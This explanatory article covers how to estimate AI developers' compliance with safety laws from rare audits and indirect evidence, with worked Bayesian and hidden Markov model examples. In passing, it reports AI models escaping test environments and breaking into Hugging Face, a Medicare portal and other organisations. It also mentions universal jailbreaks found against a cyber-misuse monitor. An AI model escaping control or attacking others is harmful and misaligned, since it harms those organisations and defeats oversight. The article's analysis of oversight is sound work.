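# Estimating AI Developers' Compliance from Infrequent Audits and Indirect Evidence

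## What is developer compliance, and why must it be estimated?

Developer compliance is the extent to which a company that builds AI models follows the safety rules that bind it, whether a legislature or the company wrote them. People outside the company seldom observe compliance directly. An auditor may check once a year or less, and between audits outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as incident reports, published documents and the behaviour of the model that customers use. Estimating compliance means combining audit results and indirect evidence into a probability that a developer is meeting a particular obligation at a particular time. One tool for this is a latent-state model, a statistical model in which the observations depend on a condition that is rarely or never observed directly. Here that condition is the compliance state, which is whether, or how far, the developer is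 meeting the obligation.

The duty to follow one's own safety framework illustrates the difficulty. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test its models for, and what precautions it will take if a model has them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Since the start of 2026, a California law, SB 53, has made them binding on the largest companies, those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that took in more than $500 million the year before. The statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a framework. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

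The records that would reveal a breach mostly stay inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report and precautions in a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI promises to publish an account of the results but keeps the right to summarise or redact it. SB 53 also allows redactions, and it exempts from public-records requests the summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state, by default every three months.

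### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an accusation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. The group argued that the High rating required OpenAI, under its own framework, to put safeguards against misalignment in place, meaning precautions against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have done so before deployment.

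OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said the framework requires those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

To make its case, the Midas Project had to show that High cyber capability triggers the safeguards by itself, that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale (the framework applies the requirement to "large-scale internal deployment"), and that the safeguards fell short. OpenAI came close to conceding the last point. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a monitoring system that covers all internal Codex usage through the company's standard tools but reviews the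 model's actions only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The card gives no figures for the scale of internal use.

The remaining question is what the rule means. The framework's table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The phrase about autonomy appears only in the risk column, which favours the Midas Project's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. However, the risk column gives the purpose of the safeguards, and a reader may reasonably take that purpose as a limit on the requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said publicly that he saw no ambiguity.

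OpenAI could have shown that its safeguards met the standard. The other defence, which it chose, required it to be right about both the meaning of the text and the model. Its evidence about the model was indirect. The company admits in the system card that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxy evaluations, and its spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed the result. The evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated-network test, against 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest improved long-horizon autonomy. Yet the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage cyber operations run by Irregular, an outside security firm. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule the capability out, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous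 work.

The dispute involves both a question of interpretation and a question of fact. A court can settle the interpretation, but more evidence about the model would not help to do so. Anyone estimating the probability of compliance must therefore choose a reading of the rule first, or estimate the probability under each reading separately. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public does not know whether an official check took place.

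Some obligations are easier to check from outside. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. Under this framework, the company assesses each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and assigns a tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's complaint that three later releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, came without any tiers. Anyone can read the system cards and confirm that the tiers are missing. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. But outsiders can't tell from the published record whether staff assigned tiers internally and left them out of the cards.

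### Compliance on paper, in procedure and in effect

A developer complies on paper when it has published the documents that the rule calls for, with the required contents. It complies in procedure when its staff run the tests, write the reports, and obtain the pre-release decision that those documents prescribe. It complies in effect when its precautions keep the risk down to the level the rule aims for. Reading the documents is enough to check compliance on paper, but checking procedure requires access to internal records, and checking effect requires testing the safeguards.

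A company can follow its safety procedure and still leave doubt about whether its safeguards work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards against cyber misuse sufficiently minimised the risk, as the procedure requires. But outside testers engaged by OpenAI had spent 1,375 hours attacking one of those safeguards, an automated monitor, and had found six complete universal jailbreaks, each a method of getting prohibited output in all six test cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that these results did not block release, partly because other layers of monitoring and enforcement remained. That judgement may be correct, but it is about how well the safeguards work, which a complete file of signed reports would not prove.

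A high probability that a developer complies with a rule is very weak evidence of safety if the rule requires little. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's side of several disputes over these commitments and criticises a compliance document that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published shortly before SB 53 took effect. By Gallagher's account, the document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Gallagher is a critic with a position to defend, but the general point does not depend on this example.

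### The developer and its model

Engineers also use the word "compliance" for a model's behaviour. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the "policy compliance rate" measures how often the model's responses conform to OpenAI's policy on cybersecurity requests. This is separate from the developer's own compliance, since a model can score well even if its developer skipped a required assessment.

Serious misconduct by a model does not prove that its developer broke the law. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's definitions are narrow, and loss of control over a model, for instance, counts as a critical safety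 incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The incident can still be evidence of a violation, however. Soon after the attack, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, who both inferred that the model involved had reached "Critical" cyber capability, OpenAI's highest level. When a model reaches that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The two men reasoned from what the model did to what OpenAI should have done, and then asked whether OpenAI had done it. Each step can be wrong, so the incident could raise the probability of a violation without proving one.

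### A yes or no, a grade or a list

One has to decide what form the compliance state takes before estimating it. A yes or no suits an obligation with a clear boundary and a consequence for crossing it. For example, a yes or no can record whether OpenAI published risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra.

A grade suits obligations that a developer can meet more or less fully, such as testing safeguards thoroughly, and it preserves information that a cut-off discards. The developer xAI set itself a limit of 50% on a test of how often a model lies. According to Gallagher, it then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models, and later released another model that scored 49%. A yes-or-no variable separates 49% from 51% but treats 51% and 71.9% alike. That may be right for deciding a penalty, but it hides changes that matter to anyone watching a trend.

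Treating compliance as a list of separate obligations fits the law best. SB 53 provides penalties for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially misleading statement, failing to report an incident and departing from one's own framework, and a developer may do well on some of these and badly on others. The list needs an entry for "does not apply", since xAI and OpenAI both defended themselves by arguing that a requirement did not apply. The entries are also unlikely to be independent, since a company that neglects one duty may well neglect others. *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* (Atarmla, 2026), a proposal developed for tax compliance in Togo, accounts for this by giving every rule its own graded level and adding a common factor, a "compliance culture", that raises or lowers all the levels together. This leaves more unknown quantities to estimate from the same scarce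 evidence. A single yes or no for the whole company needs the least data, but it doesn't show which duty the company has neglected.

### From evidence to probability

The arithmetic here covers a single obligation that a developer either meets or violates. An audit is a direct check of that obligation by someone with access to the evidence. Audits are infrequent and can be wrong. A proxy is an indirect sign whose probability depends on whether the developer complies. Two numbers describe how reliable an audit or proxy is: sensitivity, the probability that it indicates a violation when there is one, and specificity, the probability that it indicates no violation when there is none.

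Neither number answers the question that a regulator has, which runs the other way: given the signal, how probable is a violation? The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of comparable cases in which a violation exists. An analyst who knows nothing else about a developer can use the base rate as the prior, the probability of violation before the new evidence. The probability after the evidence is the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two. With prior *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the probability of a violation after an adverse finding is

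*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

Suppose that 10% of developers are in violation, and that an audit has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. These values are for illustration only. In 1,000 such audits the expected results are:

| | Audit finds a violation | Audit finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Developer compliant | 45 | 855 | 900 |
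| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 adverse findings, 80 are correct, so a developer with an adverse finding has a 64% chance of being in violation. Of the 875 clean results, 20, or 2.3%, are for developers in violation. The audit correctly clears 95% of compliant developers, but more than a third of its adverse findings are wrong because compliant developers are so much more numerous. The 64% figure depends heavily on the share of developers in violation. It would fall to 14% if only 1% of developers were in violation and rise to 87% if 30% were.

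The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is, independent of the base rate. It is the probability of the evidence if the developer is in violation, divided by its probability if the developer is compliant. For the adverse finding it is 0.8 / 0.05, or 16, and for the clean result it is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds. After the adverse finding, odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, which is again a probability of 64%. A weak proxy with a ratio of 2 would raise the same prior only from 10% to 18%.

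Likelihood ratios help weigh the evidence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the Attorney General's office refuses comment in every case, its refusal has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. OpenAI's statement of confidence probably has a ratio close to 1, because a company would be likely to make it whether or not it had complied. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance gives the statement some weight, though the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. OpenAI's admission about its monitoring carries more weight, because a company whose safeguards clearly met the standard would have little reason to make it.

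Published error rates should also be interpreted carefully. On a set of difficult user prompts, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor had a recall (sensitivity) of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that actually belonged to the prohibited or high-risk categories, so it is a posterior probability and would change with the mix of prompts. Calculating the monitor's specificity would also require knowing the share of test prompts that belonged to those categories. Both figures measure how well the monitor detects users' dangerous requests, not how reliably an auditor would detect a breach by OpenAI.

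The calculation so far does not account for time. An audit in January 2026 would have preceded GPT-5.3-Codex, the new governance framework and GPT-6 Astra, so the 2.3% figure based on its clean result would be unlikely to still hold in September. A latent-state model, such as the relatively simple hidden Markov model, uses earlier evidence while allowing for the possibility that compliance has changed since that evidence was collected.

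## Which audits and indirect signs are available?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force required an AI developer to undergo an independent audit of its safety compliance. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the provision to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Bills in Congress that would require audits have yet to pass, according to Tam in *United States*. The available direct checks are an Illinois audit that starts in 2028, European powers of investigation, and several voluntary arrangements. Indirect signs are more numerous, but few have measured error rates.

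### Audits and investigations required by law

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its law, SB 315, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor must decide whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. This means checking whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models. The auditor also assesses internal controls and explains any material deviations. The company must supply all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, although it can restrict copying and require the auditor to read them on its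 premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois audit under SB 315 tests procedure, and the law does not direct the auditor to test whether a model is safe. The law firm Cooley, by contrast, describes AI audits as verifying how well a company's precautions work. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the law, outside the scope of the audit, so a clean result would not show that a company had reported its incidents on time. Because the standard includes the word "substantially", an auditor can notice a minor breach and still pass the company. A clean result should therefore lower the probability of a serious breach more than that of a minor one.

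The European Commission has no fixed audit schedule, but it can investigate when it chooses. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It usually starts by requesting documents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand whatever documents it needs to check compliance, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient. A company risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer, so its replies to the Commission deserve more weight than its press statements.

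The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set covered security, external evaluation and how models are monitored after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had left test environments and attacked other organisations. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or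 January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Even an investigation prompted by a public incident can therefore take months to produce a finding. Its legal reach is also uncertain. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on sale.

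Evaluating a model can test outcomes, whereas document requests mostly test procedure. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to engage outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it considers the new model similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer.

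### California's auditors and the voluntary pledges

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a public registry of AI auditors and a voluntary, state-approved tier of "independent verification organizations". The registry is due to open in 2027, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and state whether the company followed its own safety standards.

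These audits mainly test procedure, and developers decide how often to commission them. The laws offer a modest incentive to do so, since a court may consider an audit relevant when someone sues over harm from a model. But a developer that expects a poor result has less reason to commission an audit, so the audited companies may not be typical.

State officials proposed a much stronger system in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals would take effect only if the legislature passed them.

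In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. These promises could provide closer access sooner. An evaluator inside a company could watch staff run safety tests and see problems as they arise, and so check both procedure and outcomes. However, the company would still decide which meetings, records and models the evaluator could see, unless a contract or law settled the matter.

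The White House accord of September 2026 is less specific. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to use independent external auditors and to have a board committee oversee their reports. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. The pledge to use an auditor is weak evidence until the public knows what the auditor examined and how often.

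Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR's analysis relied on a model from the family that had taken part in the attack. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One of the November recommendations is therefore that California consider assigning auditors to developers itself. Such pressure could lower an audit's sensitivity, though none of this shows that METR's findings were wrong.

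### System cards, incidents and staff

System cards are the most regular indirect sign. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be part of a system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can compare the card's publication date with the model's release date, and its contents with what the statute requires.

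This comparison checks almost directly whether a developer has met its duty to publish. Most errors would come from disputes about whether a model is new or substantially modified. But the card is only indirect evidence that the developer carried out the required assessments. Staff may do an assessment and leave it out of the card, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra's missing risk tiers, or they may describe a hurried assessment as thorough. It is unknown how often either happens. The card also provides late evidence about internal use, because employees may work with a model for months before its public release.

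Incident reports are evidence of whether a developer reports serious incidents promptly and keeps risks under control. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, Illinois and New York will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

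A company with better monitoring can look worse in a count of incident reports because it detects more of its incidents. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents and report all the ones they detect. If one detects eight and the other detects two, the first files four times as many reports. A lack of reports may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that the incident did not meet the legal definition. People outside the company need another way of finding incidents to calculate what share goes unreported.

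Reports can also take months to arrive. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so such a gap does not prove that a company missed it. If the company did not know, the delay is evidence about its monitoring. Either way, an analyst should record the Medicare incident as evidence about June. The absence of a report during those 84 days was weaker evidence of compliance than it appeared.

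Employees can reveal whether a company skipped a test or misrepresented its result, so their disclosures are particularly useful for judging procedure. SB 53 protects risk-management staff who report catastrophic dangers, and California law also protects employees who report a violation of any statute. California's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. But an employee may know only some of the facts or hold a grudge, and people who fear for their careers may stay quiet.

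Some disclosures have little to do with compliance. CBS News reports that in September a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher alleged that AI companies were building a tool that could threaten human existence by the end of the decade. This serious claim about risk does not identify a rule that either company broke. More specific reports to regulators may stay confidential for months or years. The sensitivity of this evidence is unknown because there is no reliable count of the violations that staff knew about.

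### Scores for promises and transparency

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. They used a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave credit for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

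These scores measure public evidence of compliance. A company that protects its weights well may have good reasons to say little about how. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of companies with adequate security would disclose nothing, compared with 90% of those without it. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability of violation to only about 14%. A score of zero would therefore be only weak evidence of a breach. The scores also go out of date quickly, because they cover a single period and commitments that predate the current laws.

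The Foundation Model Transparency Index follows a similar approach but appears roughly once a year. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and the use of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

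The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the drop does not mean that the average developer became 18 points less transparent. Many indicators also don't match any legal duty. A developer might lose points for withholding training data details while publishing everything that SB 53 requires. The few indicators that do match a legal duty are more useful for estimating compliance than the total score. Neither set of scores includes an error rate measured against the companies' internal records.

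### Testing which model an API serves

Most customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it prompts over the internet. The provider could replace the model with a cheaper or altered version without telling them. If the replacement differs enough, the published safety test results no longer apply to the model in use, and the developer may owe the public a new transparency report. Statistical tests of an API provide evidence on the narrow question of whether the model has been replaced.

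Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the completions are. If both run the same model, two completions from different sources should be as similar, on average, as two from the same source. The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

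MMD² = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

Here *y* and *y*′ are completions from the API, *z* and *z*′ are completions from the trusted copy, E is an average, and *k* measures the similarity of two completions, for example by counting the positions where their text matches. The discrepancy is zero when the two sources have the same distribution of completions. Random variation makes the measured value differ from zero even then, so the tester sets a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

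With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median power (sensitivity) of 77.4%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 15 and a negative one about 0.24. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial API endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different distributions from Meta's published weights. Chance alone would produce only one or two positives at that false-alarm rate.

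The 11 results are strong evidence of differences, but they are not evidence of 11 safety violations, because a host may have stored the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, or added a watermark. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download one for Llama, but for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra an outsider would need the developer's help. Without that help, an outsider can detect a change by comparing today's answers with last month's, but cannot tell whether either version is the one the developer tested.

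A provider can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. If it sends a fraction *q* of requests to another model, MMD² drops to *q*² times its value for full substitution, so replacing the model for 10% of requests leaves 1% of the signal. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) evaluated this and other evasions, and found that tests using only text often failed to detect subtle or adaptive changes. Tests using the probabilities that the model assigns to each word fragment worked better, but many providers do not release these probabilities. The paper also considered secure hardware that can certify which model is running.

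*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for providers that try to recognise the tester. For each prompt, the test ranks the API's response among responses from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Because the tester does not need to repeat prompts many times, the queries look more like ordinary traffic. Tests like this can return a result quickly, but their published error rates apply to particular models and alterations, and they could detect other kinds of substitution much less often.

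### Looking for undeclared computing

A developer could also train a large model without declaring it. Estimates of undeclared computing can help show whether a company has crossed a legal threshold, such as SB 53's 10^26 operations. Researchers have mostly studied ways to make these estimates for possible international agreements, since current laws do not require developers to account for every chip.

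*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews what outsiders can learn from satellite images, power use and chip sales. A facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. A facility equal to 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

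The most direct measurement comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to show that facilities this small can't be detected, since the true sensitivity could still be about 50%. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the false-alarm rate. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip limit relies on this single analysis, and that larger facilities could also escape notice if someone hid them.

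The limit looks less serious for SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed, a 10,000-chip facility would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, and a 1,000-chip facility would need nearly eight years. A company training such a model at one site would therefore probably need a facility large enough for satellites to detect, although it could divide the work among smaller ones.

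Finding a data centre does not show what its owner is using it for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. Most presumably have an ordinary purpose. Power records are also ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines draw a large and steady load too. Getting those records would sometimes require the utility's cooperation.

Data on chip sales help to estimate the maximum amount of computing power that could be hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Knowing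 who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Satellite images can also lag behind construction, and ownership estimates behind sales, so neither gives a current picture of a developer's training.

### The available evidence compared

The table's rows are not independent, since a missing system card, for example, can also lower a transparency score.

| Evidence | Frequency | Obligation it bears on | Error rates |
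|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 audit | Yearly from 2028 | Following a framework and publishing reports | Unknown; audits have yet to start |
| EU information request | When the Commission chooses | Risk assessment, security, monitoring and copyright duties | Unknown |
| EU model evaluation | When the Commission chooses | Assessing and reducing risks | Unknown |
| Audit by a California-registered auditor | When a developer commissions one | Internal controls needed under state law | Unknown |
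| Embedded evaluators | Potentially continuous | Depends on the access agreed | Unknown |
| White House accord audit | No binding schedule | Voluntary internal controls | Unknown |
| System card | At each major release | Publishing assessments; indirectly, carrying them out | Low for publication; unknown for the assessments |
| Incident report | After an incident; the Medicare case took 84 days | Reporting incidents and controlling risks | Unknown |
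| Staff disclosure | Irregular | Following procedure and making truthful statements | Unknown |
| Score for White House commitments | One study of 2023 commitments | Voluntary promises | Unknown against internal records |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Roughly yearly | Disclosure, only partly required by law | Unknown against internal records |
| API identity test | On demand | Serving the model that the developer described and tested | Median sensitivity 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' test; lower for some evasions |
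| Satellite detection | As new images arrive | Declaring large-scale computing | All sites found above 10 megawatts, none of four below; false-alarm rate unknown |
| Power records | Continuous if utilities cooperate | Declaring large-scale computing | Unknown |
| Chip ownership records | Periodic estimates | Declaring large-scale computing | About 78% of chips traced to an owner; accuracy of the tracing unknown |

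## How does the model turn evidence into a probability?

A hidden Markov model estimates a developer's current compliance by carrying the previous estimate forward in time and correcting it whenever new evidence arrives. "Hidden" refers to the compliance state, and "Markov" to the simplifying assumption that next month's state depends on this month's state but not on any earlier one.

This example uses made-up numbers and an imaginary developer with a single obligation, which it either meets or violates each month.

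### The parts of the model

The model has three parts. The transition probabilities describe how the state changes from one month to the next. A compliant developer has a 3% chance of being in violation a month later, and a developer in violation has a 10% chance of having returned to compliance. Together these numbers form the transition matrix:

| State this month | Compliant next month | In violation next month |
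|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| In violation | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The initial probability is the chance that the developer is in violation before the analyst considers any evidence. One natural choice is the long-run share of time that such a developer spends in violation. Compliance lasts 1/0.03, or about 33, months on average and violation lasts 1/0.10, or 10, so the developer is in violation for about 10 months out of every 43, or 23.1% of the time. An analyst with a better base rate can use that instead.

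The observation probabilities link the hidden state to the evidence. The audit has the same sensitivity (0.8) and specificity (0.95) as in the earlier base-rate calculation. The proxy is a monthly check of public information that raises an alarm 40% of the time when the developer is in violation and 10% of the time when it is compliant.

| Evidence | Probability in violation | Probability in compliance | Likelihood ratio |
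|---|---|---|---|
| Audit finds a violation | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Audit finds nothing | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Proxy raises an alarm | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Proxy stays silent | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

These parts are enough to calculate the probability of any complete history. Write *x*ₜ for the state in month *t* and *y*ₜ for that month's evidence. The joint likelihood, which is the probability of a particular sequence of states together with the evidence, is a product with one transition and one observation for each month:

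P(*x*₀, …, *x*ₜ, *y*₀, …, *y*ₜ) = P(*x*₀) P(*y*₀ | *x*₀) × P(*x*₁ | *x*₀) P(*y*₁ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁) P(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ).

Suppose that an audit finds nothing in month 0 and the proxy raises an alarm in month 1. Four histories could have produced this evidence:

| Month 0 | Month 1 | Calculation | Joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Compliant | 0.769 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.10 | 0.0709 |
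| Compliant | In violation | 0.769 × 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.40 | 0.0088 |
| In violation | Compliant | 0.231 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| In violation | In violation | 0.231 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 | 0.0166 |

The four values add up to about 0.097, the probability of seeing this evidence. The two histories that end in violation contribute 0.025 of that total, so the probability of a violation in month 1, given this evidence, is about 26%. Most of the 0.025 comes from the history in which the developer was already in violation and the audit missed it.

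### Updating the estimate each month

Listing histories soon becomes impractical because their number doubles every month, reaching 8,192 after thirteen months. The forward recursion gives the same answer while keeping only one number from month to month, the current probability of violation. This works because, under the Markov rule, once an analyst has this month's probability, the path that led to it doesn't affect next month's.

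Each month has two steps. The predict step allows for the possibility that the developer's state has changed. If *a* is the chance of entering violation, *b* the chance of leaving it, and *p*ₜ₋₁ last month's estimate, the predicted probability is

*q*ₜ = (1 − *b*) × *p*ₜ₋₁ + *a* × (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁).

The first term covers developers that were in violation and stayed there, and the second covers those that have just entered it. The update step then applies Bayes' rule to the month's evidence. If *e*ₜ(V) is the probability of that evidence in violation and *e*ₜ(C) its probability in compliance, the new estimate is

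*p*ₜ = *e*ₜ(V) × *q*ₜ / [*e*ₜ(V) × *q*ₜ + *e*ₜ(C) × (1 − *q*ₜ)].

The update is often easier to do with odds and likelihood ratios. When a month has both an audit result and a proxy reading, the model multiplies their ratios, so an adverse audit with an alarm has a ratio of 16 × 4, or 64. In a month without an audit, the model runs the predict step and then updates on the proxy alone. If the proxy is missing too, the predicted probability becomes the new estimate.

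In the example, the clean audit in month 0 lowers the odds of violation from 0.30 to 0.063, which lowers the probability from 23.1% to 5.9%. If nobody then checks the proxy until month 12, the predict step raises the probability to 8.2% in month 1 (0.90 × 0.059 + 0.03 × 0.941) and to 19.9% by month 12. If the check that month produces an alarm, the odds rise fourfold, from 0.25 to 0.99, and the probability reaches 49.8%.

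| Month | Evidence | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Audit finds nothing | 23.1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | None | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 6 | None | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 12 | Proxy raises an alarm | 19.9% | 49.8% |

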